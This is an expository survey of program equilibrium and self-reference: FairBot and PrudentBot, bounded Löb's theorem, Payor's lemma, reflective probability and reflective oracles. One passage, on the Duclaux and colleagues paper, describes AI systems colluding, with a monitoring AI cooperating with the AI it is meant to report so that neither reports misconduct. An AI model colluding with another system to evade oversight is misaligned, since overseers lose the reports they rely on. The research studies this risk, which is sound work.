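FairBots can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal theories, as long as the theories share a part strong enough for the argument. For example, one FairBot could use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

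FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, because FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with X if it finds proofs that X cooperates with PrudentBot and that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It uses PA for the first proof and PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent for the second.

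The extra axiom matters because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it has no such proof. But a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable, so PrudentBot needs the stronger theory to prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. Each agent's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's, as with two FairBots, and both cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason, but it would defect against itself if it used PA for both proofs.

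In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with the action of the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Definitions like these can be written in the provability logic GL, so a computer can work out what any two such programs will do. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Without such a check, a program of this kind that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot. The researchers also tried to define a best program of this kind, but found several obstacles to any natural definition.

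### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined isn't a real program, because no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. A practical version would search only for proofs of up to k symbols. One might expect two such programs to defect, because each would seem to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, and an endless chain can't fit into k symbols.

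Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that they cooperate if k is large enough. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let φ(k) be a formula about the number k. In the form used for these programs, the theorem is as follows. Suppose that for some number k₁, T proves

for every k > k₁, □ₖφ(k) → φ(k).

Then there is a number k₂ such that for every k > k₂, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. For the limited FairBot, φ(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". T can prove the premise from the program's definition, so for large k the program finds the proof and cooperates. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), the journal version, emphasizes that such agents can cooperate with each other and still be unexploitable.

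The theorem avoids the endless chain by treating k as a variable, so T can carry out Löb's argument once for all k, in a proof of fixed length. Applying the result to a particular k only requires writing down k, which takes about log k symbols. Löb's argument uses the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable, so T must also verify this short proof, which takes more symbols than the proof itself. Critch's 2016 condition requires the limit to grow faster than the length of this verification. Later work on these programs assumed that the length of a verification is proportional to the length of the proof.

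Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this assumption with a proof. For a specific system, PA with names for the two actions, they showed that the length of the verification is bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough, because any fixed power of log k is smaller than k when k is large. The bound is very loose, though. If the original proof had log₂ k symbols and verifying it took the 16th power of that number, the verification would fit into k symbols only for k above about 3 × 10^32. The real threshold could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't give one.

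Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. This took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, 96,000 of them for the bound on verification. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but this doesn't affect its reliability because Lean checks every theorem.

### What the limited programs do

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when the limited FairBot, which they call DupocBot, plays against its mirror image, CupodBot, a problem that had been open since 2022. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

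The solution is to swap the names of the two actions. The axioms treat these names alike, so the swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. If we swap the actions in both programs, each search therefore succeeds or fails as before, and each program takes the opposite action. But the swap also turns each program into the other, so the match is still between DupocBot and CupodBot. One must therefore cooperate and the other defect. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

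Another result resembles the five-and-ten problem. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against everyone, although an earlier paper had concluded that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID could prove that it will defect, it could also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", because the premise would be false, and so it would defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, a proof that it defects therefore exists, whatever the opponent does.

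PrudentBot is harder to adapt to proofs of limited length. It has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and if the opponent also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search fails. Proving that a search of up to k symbols fails may take more than k symbols. For example, suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof of up to k symbols that it defects, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So in a sound system it finds none and defects, but any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols.

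Duclaux and colleagues built a limited PrudentBot, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on an open problem. Cooperation would require that the proof system can prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about k symbols, and nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. Of the 78 pairings among their 12 main programs, 69 have a proven outcome and the other nine depend on this problem.

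The paper's practical concern is that AI systems might cooperate when people don't want them to. For example, if one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation could mean that neither reports anything. Such systems usually have less information about each other than a program that reads its opponent's full source code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that have only a probability for each program the opponent might be. A program cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with reaches some threshold. DupocBot loses its guarantee in this setting because the actual opponent may be one that defects.

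Eight programs competed in simulations under replicator dynamics, in which programs that score above average become more common. When programs could identify their opponents exactly, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot was the only program that survived in every one. These results assume that the short proofs of consistency don't exist. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations ended in full cooperation and 41 were still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

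When programs had only partial information about their opponents, cooperation appeared suddenly as that information increased. In one set of simulations, programs received signals based on how their opponents behave, and the threshold was 0.8. When the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. With a threshold of 0.5, 14% was enough. These figures depend on which eight programs were included, and they are little guide to how much information neural networks would need. A more general theorem shows that if both players can make their programs do anything without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes (without random choices) are those of the original game, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

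### Payor's lemma

James Payor, who also designed Bot*, found a result that can replace Löb's theorem in proofs of cooperation. Payor's lemma, which has a short proof, is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

1. x → (□x → x), by elementary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because T has just proved line 4.
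6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence, or the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma using a group of people who must decide whether to cooperate. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group verifies that everyone will cooperate, everyone will. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. Suppose each member commits to cooperating if the group can verify that it is trustworthy. Together, these commitments give □(□x → x) → x, so by the lemma everyone cooperates. A reader of Demski's post compares this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to contribute to a project if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally.

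In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch used the lemma to prove that three agents cooperate, and estimated that this approach makes the proofs about a third as long. That could matter for programs with a limit on proof length. For ordinary provability, however, the new condition is equivalent to the old one, because line 2 shows that □x implies □(□x → x) and Löb's theorem gives the converse. So a member who waits for a proof that the group is trustworthy cooperates in exactly the same cases as one who waits for a proof that everyone will cooperate.

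For agents that use probabilities, trusting one's belief in x may differ from believing x. Löb's theorem makes the two equivalent, which is clearly wrong for probabilities. A weather forecaster can be confident that their forecasts are accurate and still think it probably won't rain tomorrow. Demski also considers cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, especially when agents use a general decision procedure instead of a fixed strategy like FairBot's. Two agents may fail to cooperate because one uses a slightly stronger theory, even if both are nearly certain that both theories are sound.

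Payor's lemma looks easier to extend to probabilities, but Demski has not yet found a decision procedure based on such an extension. One candidate for the underlying logic is a system of probabilities that can refer to themselves. The AI Alignment Forum's *Payor's Lemma* page lists a post by Yudhister Kumar about one such logic in which the lemma holds.

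## A probability function that describes itself

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a system of this kind in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). By Tarski's theorem, a language like that of arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. The paper shows that such a language can contain a symbol for a probability function over its own sentences, and that the function can describe its own values with errors smaller than any positive fraction. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group proved that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that worked.

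The paper's introduction, part of which appears in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, explains what was wrong with the older responses to Tarski. The most popular response is to discuss a language's truths only in a richer language. Another is to leave sentences such as the liar neither true nor false, but then the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary statements about self-reference end up undefined along with the paradoxes. Assigning probabilities instead gives at least some information about every sentence.

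### Coherent probabilities and a symbol for them

Let ℙ be a function that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues call ℙ coherent if its values come from a single probability distribution over complete theories, which settle every sentence without contradiction. ℙ(φ) is the total probability of the theories that contain φ. Contradictions therefore have probability 0, and ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ). They also require ℙ to give probability 1 to everything that some starting theory T proves.

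This last requirement is logical omniscience again. A reader of the announcement asked whether the method might yield a probability for P = NP, an open question in computer science. Another replied that if the axioms settle the question, the statement's probability is already 0 or 1, and only a proof will show which. The system therefore deals with self-reference but not with limited computation.

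The next step is to add a symbol, P, to the language. ℙ(φ) is a number, while P(φ), short for P(⌜φ⌝), is an expression that can occur in sentences. For example, "P(φ) < 0.3" is a sentence, and ℙ gives it a probability like any other. Nothing yet requires P to match ℙ, so a coherent function could give probability 1 to both φ and "P(φ) = 0".

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

The diagonal lemma rules out the obvious way to connect them, which is to require that ℙ give probability 1 to "P(φ) = r" whenever ℙ(φ) is exactly r. The lemma supplies a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

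1. Suppose ℙ(G) = 1. Then "P(G) = 1" has probability 1. This sentence contradicts G, so ℙ(G) = 0.
2. Suppose ℙ(G) is less than 1, say 0.9. Then "P(G) = 0.9" has probability 1. This sentence implies G, so ℙ(G) = 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent function has exact knowledge of itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. Their probabilistic reflection principle is that for every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and for all rational numbers a and b,

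if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The second case above still leads to a contradiction. If ℙ(G) were 0.9, for example, then "P(G) < 0.95" would have probability 1, and so would G. So ℙ(G) must be 1. But the first case no longer leads to a contradiction, because the principle gives probability 1 to "P(G) > 0.9", "P(G) > 0.99", "P(G) > 0.999" and so on, but not to "P(G) = 1". Since G has probability 1, so does "P(G) < 1".

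No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and the rest, but an ordinary number can satisfy any finite selection of these conditions. By a basic theorem of logic, a set of sentences is consistent if every finite part of it is. The complete theories behind ℙ can therefore describe number systems with extra, nonstandard members, in which P(G) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. A reasoner with these degrees of belief gives G probability 1 but is certain that it gives G slightly less. This belief is false by only an infinitesimal. Christiano was happy to accept the error, pointing out that programmers never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers in a computer.

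Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If ℙ gave it more than 0.3, the principle would make ℙ certain that it is false, and if ℙ gave it less, certain that it is true. The only stable value is therefore 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that its probability for the sentence is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability is slightly under 0.3.

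One reader suspected that the principle was trivial, since a function might satisfy it by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Coherence prevents this, because "P(φ) < 0.4" and "P(φ) > 0.6" can't both have probability 1. Coherence also gives a converse to the principle:

if ℙ(a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

If the function assigns positive probability to the statement that P(φ) lies in the closed interval [a, b], then ℙ(φ) does lie in that interval. If ℙ(φ) were above b, for instance, "P(φ) > b" would have probability 1, so the statement about the interval would have probability 0.

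### Why such a function exists

The existence proof starts with A, the set of all coherent functions that give probability 1 to T. Most of these functions describe themselves incorrectly. For each ℙ in A, f(ℙ) is the set of functions in A that give probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of ℙ. The members of f(ℙ) describe ℙ correctly, though they may differ from it. ℙ satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to f(ℙ).

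The sentence about 30%, S, shows why such a function should exist. Let x be ℙ(S). If x is less than 0.3, a function that describes ℙ correctly must give S probability 1. If x is more than 0.3, it must give S probability 0. If x is exactly 0.3, it may give S any probability, because open intervals around 0.3 don't settle whether P(S) is below 0.3. Plotted against x, the permitted values form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the permitted value equals x, crosses the drop at 0.3. If the intervals included their endpoints, the function would have to give S probability 0 when x is 0.3. The drop would then be a gap, and the diagonal would pass through it without meeting a permitted value.

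Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does the same for all sentences at once. Its infinite-dimensional form applies to a map that takes each point of a set A to a subset of A. Some point belongs to the subset it is mapped to if the following conditions hold.

- A is nonempty, convex and compact. Convex means that A contains every average of two of its members. Compactness holds here because each function is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per sentence, and the conditions that define A survive when we take limits.
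- Each f(ℙ) is nonempty and convex. To find a member, take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as the function ℙ itself. Averages cause no trouble, because if two functions give a sentence probability 1, so does their average.
- The map has a closed graph. If functions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … approach ℙ, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, with each Qₙ in f(ℙₙ), then Q is in f(ℙ).

The proof needs open intervals to show that the graph is closed. If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then for all large enough n, ℙₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b. So Qₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and in the limit Q does too. This argument fails if the interval includes its endpoints. Suppose ℙₙ(φ) = 1 − 1/n, and each Qₙ gives probability 1 to "P(φ) = 1 − 1/n". Then ℙ(φ) = 1, but every Qₙ gives probability 1 to "P(φ) < 1", and so does Q. Q also gives probability 1 to "P(φ) > 1 − 1/m" for every ordinary positive integer m, so under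 Q, P(φ) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal. Christiano and colleagues tried to make closed intervals work but did not succeed.

The proof assumes that the axioms of T don't mention P. This is restrictive because a reasoner may want to apply its axioms to statements about its own beliefs, for example to form the set of all sentences with probability above one half. A reader of the announcement described a small change that allows this in set theory, and Christiano agreed that it looked right.

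Another reader showed that a function satisfying the principle can't give positive probability to any complete theory. Suppose φ has probability 0.6. We can construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "φ, and P(φ and ψ) < 0.3". By the same reasoning as for the 30% sentence, "φ and ψ" has probability exactly 0.3, so ψ divides φ into two equally likely parts. More self-referential sentences can halve each part again, without end. A complete theory can lie in only one part at each stage, and the parts' probabilities shrink toward 0, so the theory's probability must be 0.

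### What the function can't do

No program can compute ℙ, or even give a number above one half to every sentence PA proves and below one half to every sentence PA refutes. The obstacle is again a sentence like "the program gives this sentence a probability below one half". PA proves this sentence if the program gives it a number below one half and refutes it otherwise, so the program's number is never on the correct side.

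*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a function that satisfies the principle and that an algorithm can approach by revising its answers forever, with no point at which it signals that it has finished. The paper defines the function with a formula instead of adding a new symbol. The formula begins with a version of the chicken rule. If there is a proof that the function won't take some finite list of values, the function takes those values. So T can't rule out any such list if T is consistent. Kakutani's theorem then shows that fixed points exist, and the formula picks one by a set order of preference.

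Such a definable function can't give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. If it did, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument against definable functions in a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, where the ordinary natural numbers determine the probabilities of all arithmetical sentences. Christiano's construction allows nonstandard numbers, so an arithmetical truth that T can't prove may get a probability below 1. MIRI described the result as a definition of truth and a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which overstates it, since P describes degrees of belief and not truth.

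Nonstandard numbers also affect beliefs about whether some number, or every number, has a property. ℙ gives probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to "there is a number n such that P(G) < 1 − 1/n". Yet for each particular n, it gives "P(G) < 1 − 1/n" probability 0. A reasoner can thus be certain that some number has a property while also being certain that any given number we name lacks it. The agents in the procrastination paradox have beliefs of the same form, since each is sure that someone will press the button, though no particular agent will. This helps explain Fallenstein and Soares's report that the probabilistic system could procrastinate too.

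ℙ gives probability 1 to each true sentence "a < P(φ) < b". But any coherent function that satisfies the reflection principle must give probability 0 to the sentence R, which states the whole principle inside the language and adds that P is coherent: "P is coherent, and for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1." The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves this for a sentence of the same kind, and the sentence G is enough to prove it for R.

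1. In any theory that contains R, the argument from case 2 above applies to P, so P(G) can't be less than 1. Hence the theory contains "P(G) = 1", which makes G false.
2. If R had positive probability, so would the falsity of G, and ℙ(G) would be less than 1.
3. But the reflection principle implies that ℙ(G) = 1.

The actual principle covers only ordinary fractions, but inside a nonstandard theory, "for all a and b" also covers nonstandard fractions, including ones between P(G) and 1.

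The post grew out of a plan for the system to gain trust in itself by repeated conditioning. If it gave R some small probability, it could reason from the assumption that R is true. With a probability of 0, it can't take this first step. The function can, however, give probability 1 to its own coherence alone. Readers discussed a general principle that tolerates a small fixed error. One recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is also impossible if the error is small enough, but the proof sketch in the comments may have loopholes.

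The principle is also too weak to fix the five-and-ten problem. In a variant from the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, an agent can take $5 or accept a bet that pays $10 if a sentence K is false and nothing if it is true. K is equivalent to "P(K) < 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and the bet is worth $9. But if the agent is certain to take the $5, P(the agent bets) may be infinitesimal. The probability of K given that the agent bets is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle doesn't constrain. The ratio can be above one half, which makes the bet look worth less than $5 and gives the agent a reason to turn it down.

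### Löb's theorem with probabilities

A reasoner with probabilities may still want to trust itself in the form "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". Stuart Armstrong's 2013 argument shows that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to such sentences, so a system can prove one without being able to prove φ. Let φ be "0 = 1". The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, and therefore that it gives the negation a high probability. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.9. The statement "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1" then has a provably false premise, so the system proves it, although it refutes "0 = 1". The same argument doesn't work for provability in PA, because PA, if consistent, can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

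Armstrong also found the step where Löb's proof fails for probabilities. The proof relies on the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable. The probabilistic counterpart of this fact always loses a little precision. If the system gives a sentence a probability of at least 0.9, it can conclude only that it almost certainly gives that sentence a probability above, say, 0.89. Let L be equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ". The proof can establish "if P(L) ≥ 0.91, then φ", or the same with 0.9001, but not with 0.9 itself, so it never proves L.

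*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) studies the question using sentences like Henkin's, which is provable because of Löb's theorem. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) > 0.7", or informally, "I am probably true". If ℙ(H) is above 0.7, the reflection principle forces it to be 1, and if it is below 0.7, the principle forces it to be 0. So ℙ(H) is 0, 0.7 or 1. Löb's theorem doesn't narrow this down further, though the post's author hoped some form of it would. The existence proof still works if we consider only functions that give H probability 1, or only functions that give it 0. Two reasoners with the same axioms can therefore hold opposite and equally stable opinions about H.

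In the post's failed proof, θ is any sentence, such as "Santa Claus exists", and L is now equivalent to "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1".

1. Suppose ℙ(L) > 0. By the reflection principle, "P(L) > 0" has probability 1.
2. L and "P(L) > 0" together imply "P(θ) = 1", so "P(θ) = 1" has positive probability.
3. By the converse of the principle, ℙ(θ) = 1.

This proves that if ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1, which is what L states about ℙ. Löb's proof would next conclude L, but we can't do that here. L amounts to "P(L) is exactly 0 or P(θ) is exactly 1", and the principle doesn't guarantee that ℙ assigns probability 1 to true statements about its own exact values. If ℙ(θ) < 1, then ℙ(L) = 0, even though L describes ℙ correctly. Changing the numbers or replacing "greater than" with "at least" doesn't make the proof work, because some step always needs the opposite kind of inequality.

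### Should a rational person be coherent?

Philosophers came to the same sentences through questions about rational belief. Many hold that rational degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and one argument for this is that coherent beliefs are more accurate. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that this connection between coherence and accuracy fails when self-reference is involved. Suppose someone has a degree of belief in the sentence S, "My degree of belief in S is below 0.5", and another in its negation. We can measure their inaccuracy by taking the difference between each degree of belief and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), squaring each difference, and adding the squares.

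A coherent person does best by believing S to degree 0.5. S is then false, so the beliefs in S and its negation are each off by 0.5, and their squared errors total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Any other coherent choice scores worse. But someone who believes S to degree 0.5 and its negation to degree 1 has a total of only 0.25, because the second belief is exactly right. So if the aim is accuracy, the person's degrees of belief in S and its negation should add up to 1.5.

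Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that Caie's way of applying the accuracy rule conflicts with other principles of rationality that also seem hard to give up, which is a reason to doubt the rule. For example, "S, and 0 = 0" is equivalent to S, yet to score best a person must give S 0.5, which makes both sentences false, and give the longer sentence 0. That is an odd recommendation for a norm of accuracy. Caie's rule judges beliefs partly by how they change the facts they are about. If we instead hold the facts fixed and ask which belief would fit them best, no answer is stable. A belief of 0.5 or above makes S false, so the best belief is 0, but a belief of 0 makes S true, so the best belief is 1. Christiano's function stays coherent by giving S and its negation 0.5 each, but it doesn't assign probability 1 to the claim that these values are exactly 0.5.

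The revision theory of truth uses this kind of instability. It starts with a guess about which sentences are true, works out which would be true if the guess were right, and repeats. "0 = 0 is true" settles, while the liar keeps switching between true and false. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) base a sentence's probability on how often it is true along the sequence. The liar is true at every other stage, which suggests a probability of one half. Suppose that A is "neither A nor B is true" and B is "A is true". If both start false, only A is true at the next stage, only B at the one after, and then both are false again, so each is true a third of the time. These numbers measure how a sentence behaves under revision, but it isn't obvious that anyone should bet according to them.

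Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) adapts a method Saul Kripke devised for truth. It starts with a collection of weighted possible worlds in which no sentence about probability is true or false yet. In each round, "P(φ) > r" becomes true if the worlds where φ is already true have a total weight above r. Rounds continue until nothing changes. Most sentences end up with a definite probability, but some get only a range, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. Even "G or not G" doesn't get probability 1, which is the kind of gap Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid. But the method does allow a form of exact self-knowledge, as long as we state it with a truth predicate. If "P(φ) > r" is true, then it has probability 1. Paradoxical sentences don't produce a contradiction, because the claims about their probabilities that would lead to one never become true.

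Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, keep classical logic and single-valued probabilities, and ask which basic axioms can hold of a type-free probability function, meaning one that applies to sentences about itself. Their simpler system has the usual laws of probability and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. It has no axiom that whatever has probability 1 is true. The system can accommodate little self-knowledge. Suppose we add the axiom "if P(φ) = 1, then P(P(φ) = 1) = 1", and consider the sentence G again.

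1. The system proves that if P(G) = 1, then G is false. By the rule, this implication has probability 1.
2. If P(G) = 1, then by the new axiom "P(G) = 1" has probability 1, and so does the falsity of G. This is impossible, so P(G) is less than 1.
3. This is what G states, so the system proves G, and by the rule P(G) = 1.

The system is now inconsistent. It also becomes inconsistent if we add that whenever a sentence has a probability below 1, this fact has probability 1, or if we add the converse. The contradiction in the example arises because the rule applies to everything that follows from the new axiom, so the axiom might still be true of some probability function. We can safely add the principle "if P(P(φ) = 1) = 1, then P(φ) = 1". It matches the converse of Christiano's principle, under which a belief about an exact value is right if it has a probability above 0.

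A form of Löb's obstacle remains in this system. Because the system proves that P(0 = 1) = 0, it avoids the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem in the way Armstrong described. But it can't prove "if φ is provable, then P(φ) = 1" for every φ, although its rule gives every theorem probability 1. If it could, it would prove that 0 = 1 would have probability 1 if it were provable. It could then conclude that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So a reasoner of this kind can't be sure that it will believe whatever it proves. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent system could prove that, whenever "φ is provable" has positive probability, φ has probability 1 conditional on being provable.

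## An oracle that answers questions about the machines consulting it

A machine that looks up a prediction of its own output and then outputs the opposite defeats any predictor that always gives the same answer to the same question. Giving the predictor more computing power doesn't help. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, it could predict ordinary programs but not machines that consult the oracle themselves.

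*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the problem by letting the predictor answer some questions at random. Its reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that may consult the same oracle. The oracle is closely related to Christiano's probability function, but it deals with programs instead of sentences and doesn't need infinitesimals.

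### When the oracle may answer at random

The machines can flip coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1. Each query is a question of the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where p is a fraction. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle answers by these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must answer 1, for "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle must answer 0, for "no".
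- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Each random answer is independent of the others, even when a machine repeats the same query.

Let L be a machine that asks the oracle about L itself, with p = 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that L outputs 1.

1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1. L would then always output 0, so q would be 0.
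2. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0. L would then always output 1, so q would be 1.
3. So q is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers 1 half of the time.

A machine that asks the question about itself 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer still outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, by the same argument. If L asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, q must be 0.3, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. This case is the counterpart of Yudkowsky's sentence about 30%.

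Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem again to prove that one oracle can follow the rules for all machines at once. They start with a guess at two lists of probabilities, one for the oracle answering 1 to each query and one for each machine outputting 1. Another pair of lists counts as a correction of the guess if it meets two conditions.

- For each query, the corrected answer is 1 if the machine's guessed probability is above p, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any answer probability will do.
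- For each machine, the corrected probability comes from looking one step ahead. If the machine halts, the probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it flips a coin or consults the oracle, the probability is the average of the guesses for the two states it might enter, weighted by the chance of each.

By Kakutani's theorem, some guess is a correction of itself, and that guess's first list describes a reflective oracle. The oracle's freedom to give either answer when the probability is exactly p plays the same role as the open intervals in Christiano's principle.

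The proof also covers machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5. Its answers switch somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5, which in effect divides the 0.2 probability of never halting between the two outputs.

### Approaching an oracle without computing it

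Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a search that approaches one. At stage k, a candidate gives answer probabilities for only the first k queries in a list of all queries, rounded to multiples of 2^−k. The search runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects the candidate if its answers already break the rules. Otherwise, it extends the candidate to one more query, with finer rounding. When every extension fails, it goes back and tries another candidate.

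Rounded versions of a true reflective oracle never fail this test, so the search can always continue. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the choice at that stage changes only finitely often. The chosen candidates therefore approach a reflective oracle, which makes this oracle limit-computable. But the search gives no signal when an answer has become final.

No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. We could then build a machine that runs this program on the query about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the more likely answer. Unlike L, this machine never consults the oracle, so it always gives the same output, and the rules force the oracle's answer to match that output. The probability that the oracle answers 1 is therefore either 0 or 1, and an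 estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. So the machine outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which contradicts the rules.

### From best responses to Nash equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs that know each other's code can't both predict each other, because the one that predicted it would lose would switch its choice. Game theory's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The game's only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. But game theory gets this answer by treating players as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the same result for players that are ordinary programs in each other's environment.

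Their agent has a model of the world, which is a program that takes the agent's action as an input and may contain other agents. The agent can't simply run the model, because the other agents might be running models that contain it. Instead, it describes a machine E that tries each action once in the model and then outputs 1 with probability

(1 + payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0) / 2,

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. So the agent asks the oracle whether E's probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is 1. The agent never runs E, and its program ends after one query, so there is no infinite loop.

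In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the $5, with a payoff of 0.5, and let action 0 be taking the $10, with a payoff of 1. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.25, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent takes the $10. Spurious proofs cannot mislead the agent here, but only because the designers supplied a model of both actions' consequences. The agents that search for proofs had to work out those consequences themselves.

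Suppose that in matching pennies action 1 is heads, a win is worth 1, and the first and second players choose heads with probabilities a and b. The first player wins with probability b by choosing heads and 1 − b by choosing tails, so its machine E outputs 1 with probability (1 + b − (1 − b))/2 = b. The second player's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. If b were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so a would be 1. The second player's machine would then output 1 with probability 0, so the second player would always choose tails, and b would be 0.
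2. If b were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails and the second would always choose heads, so b would be 1.
3. So b is 1/2. If a were anything else, the second player would always make the same choice, so a is also 1/2.

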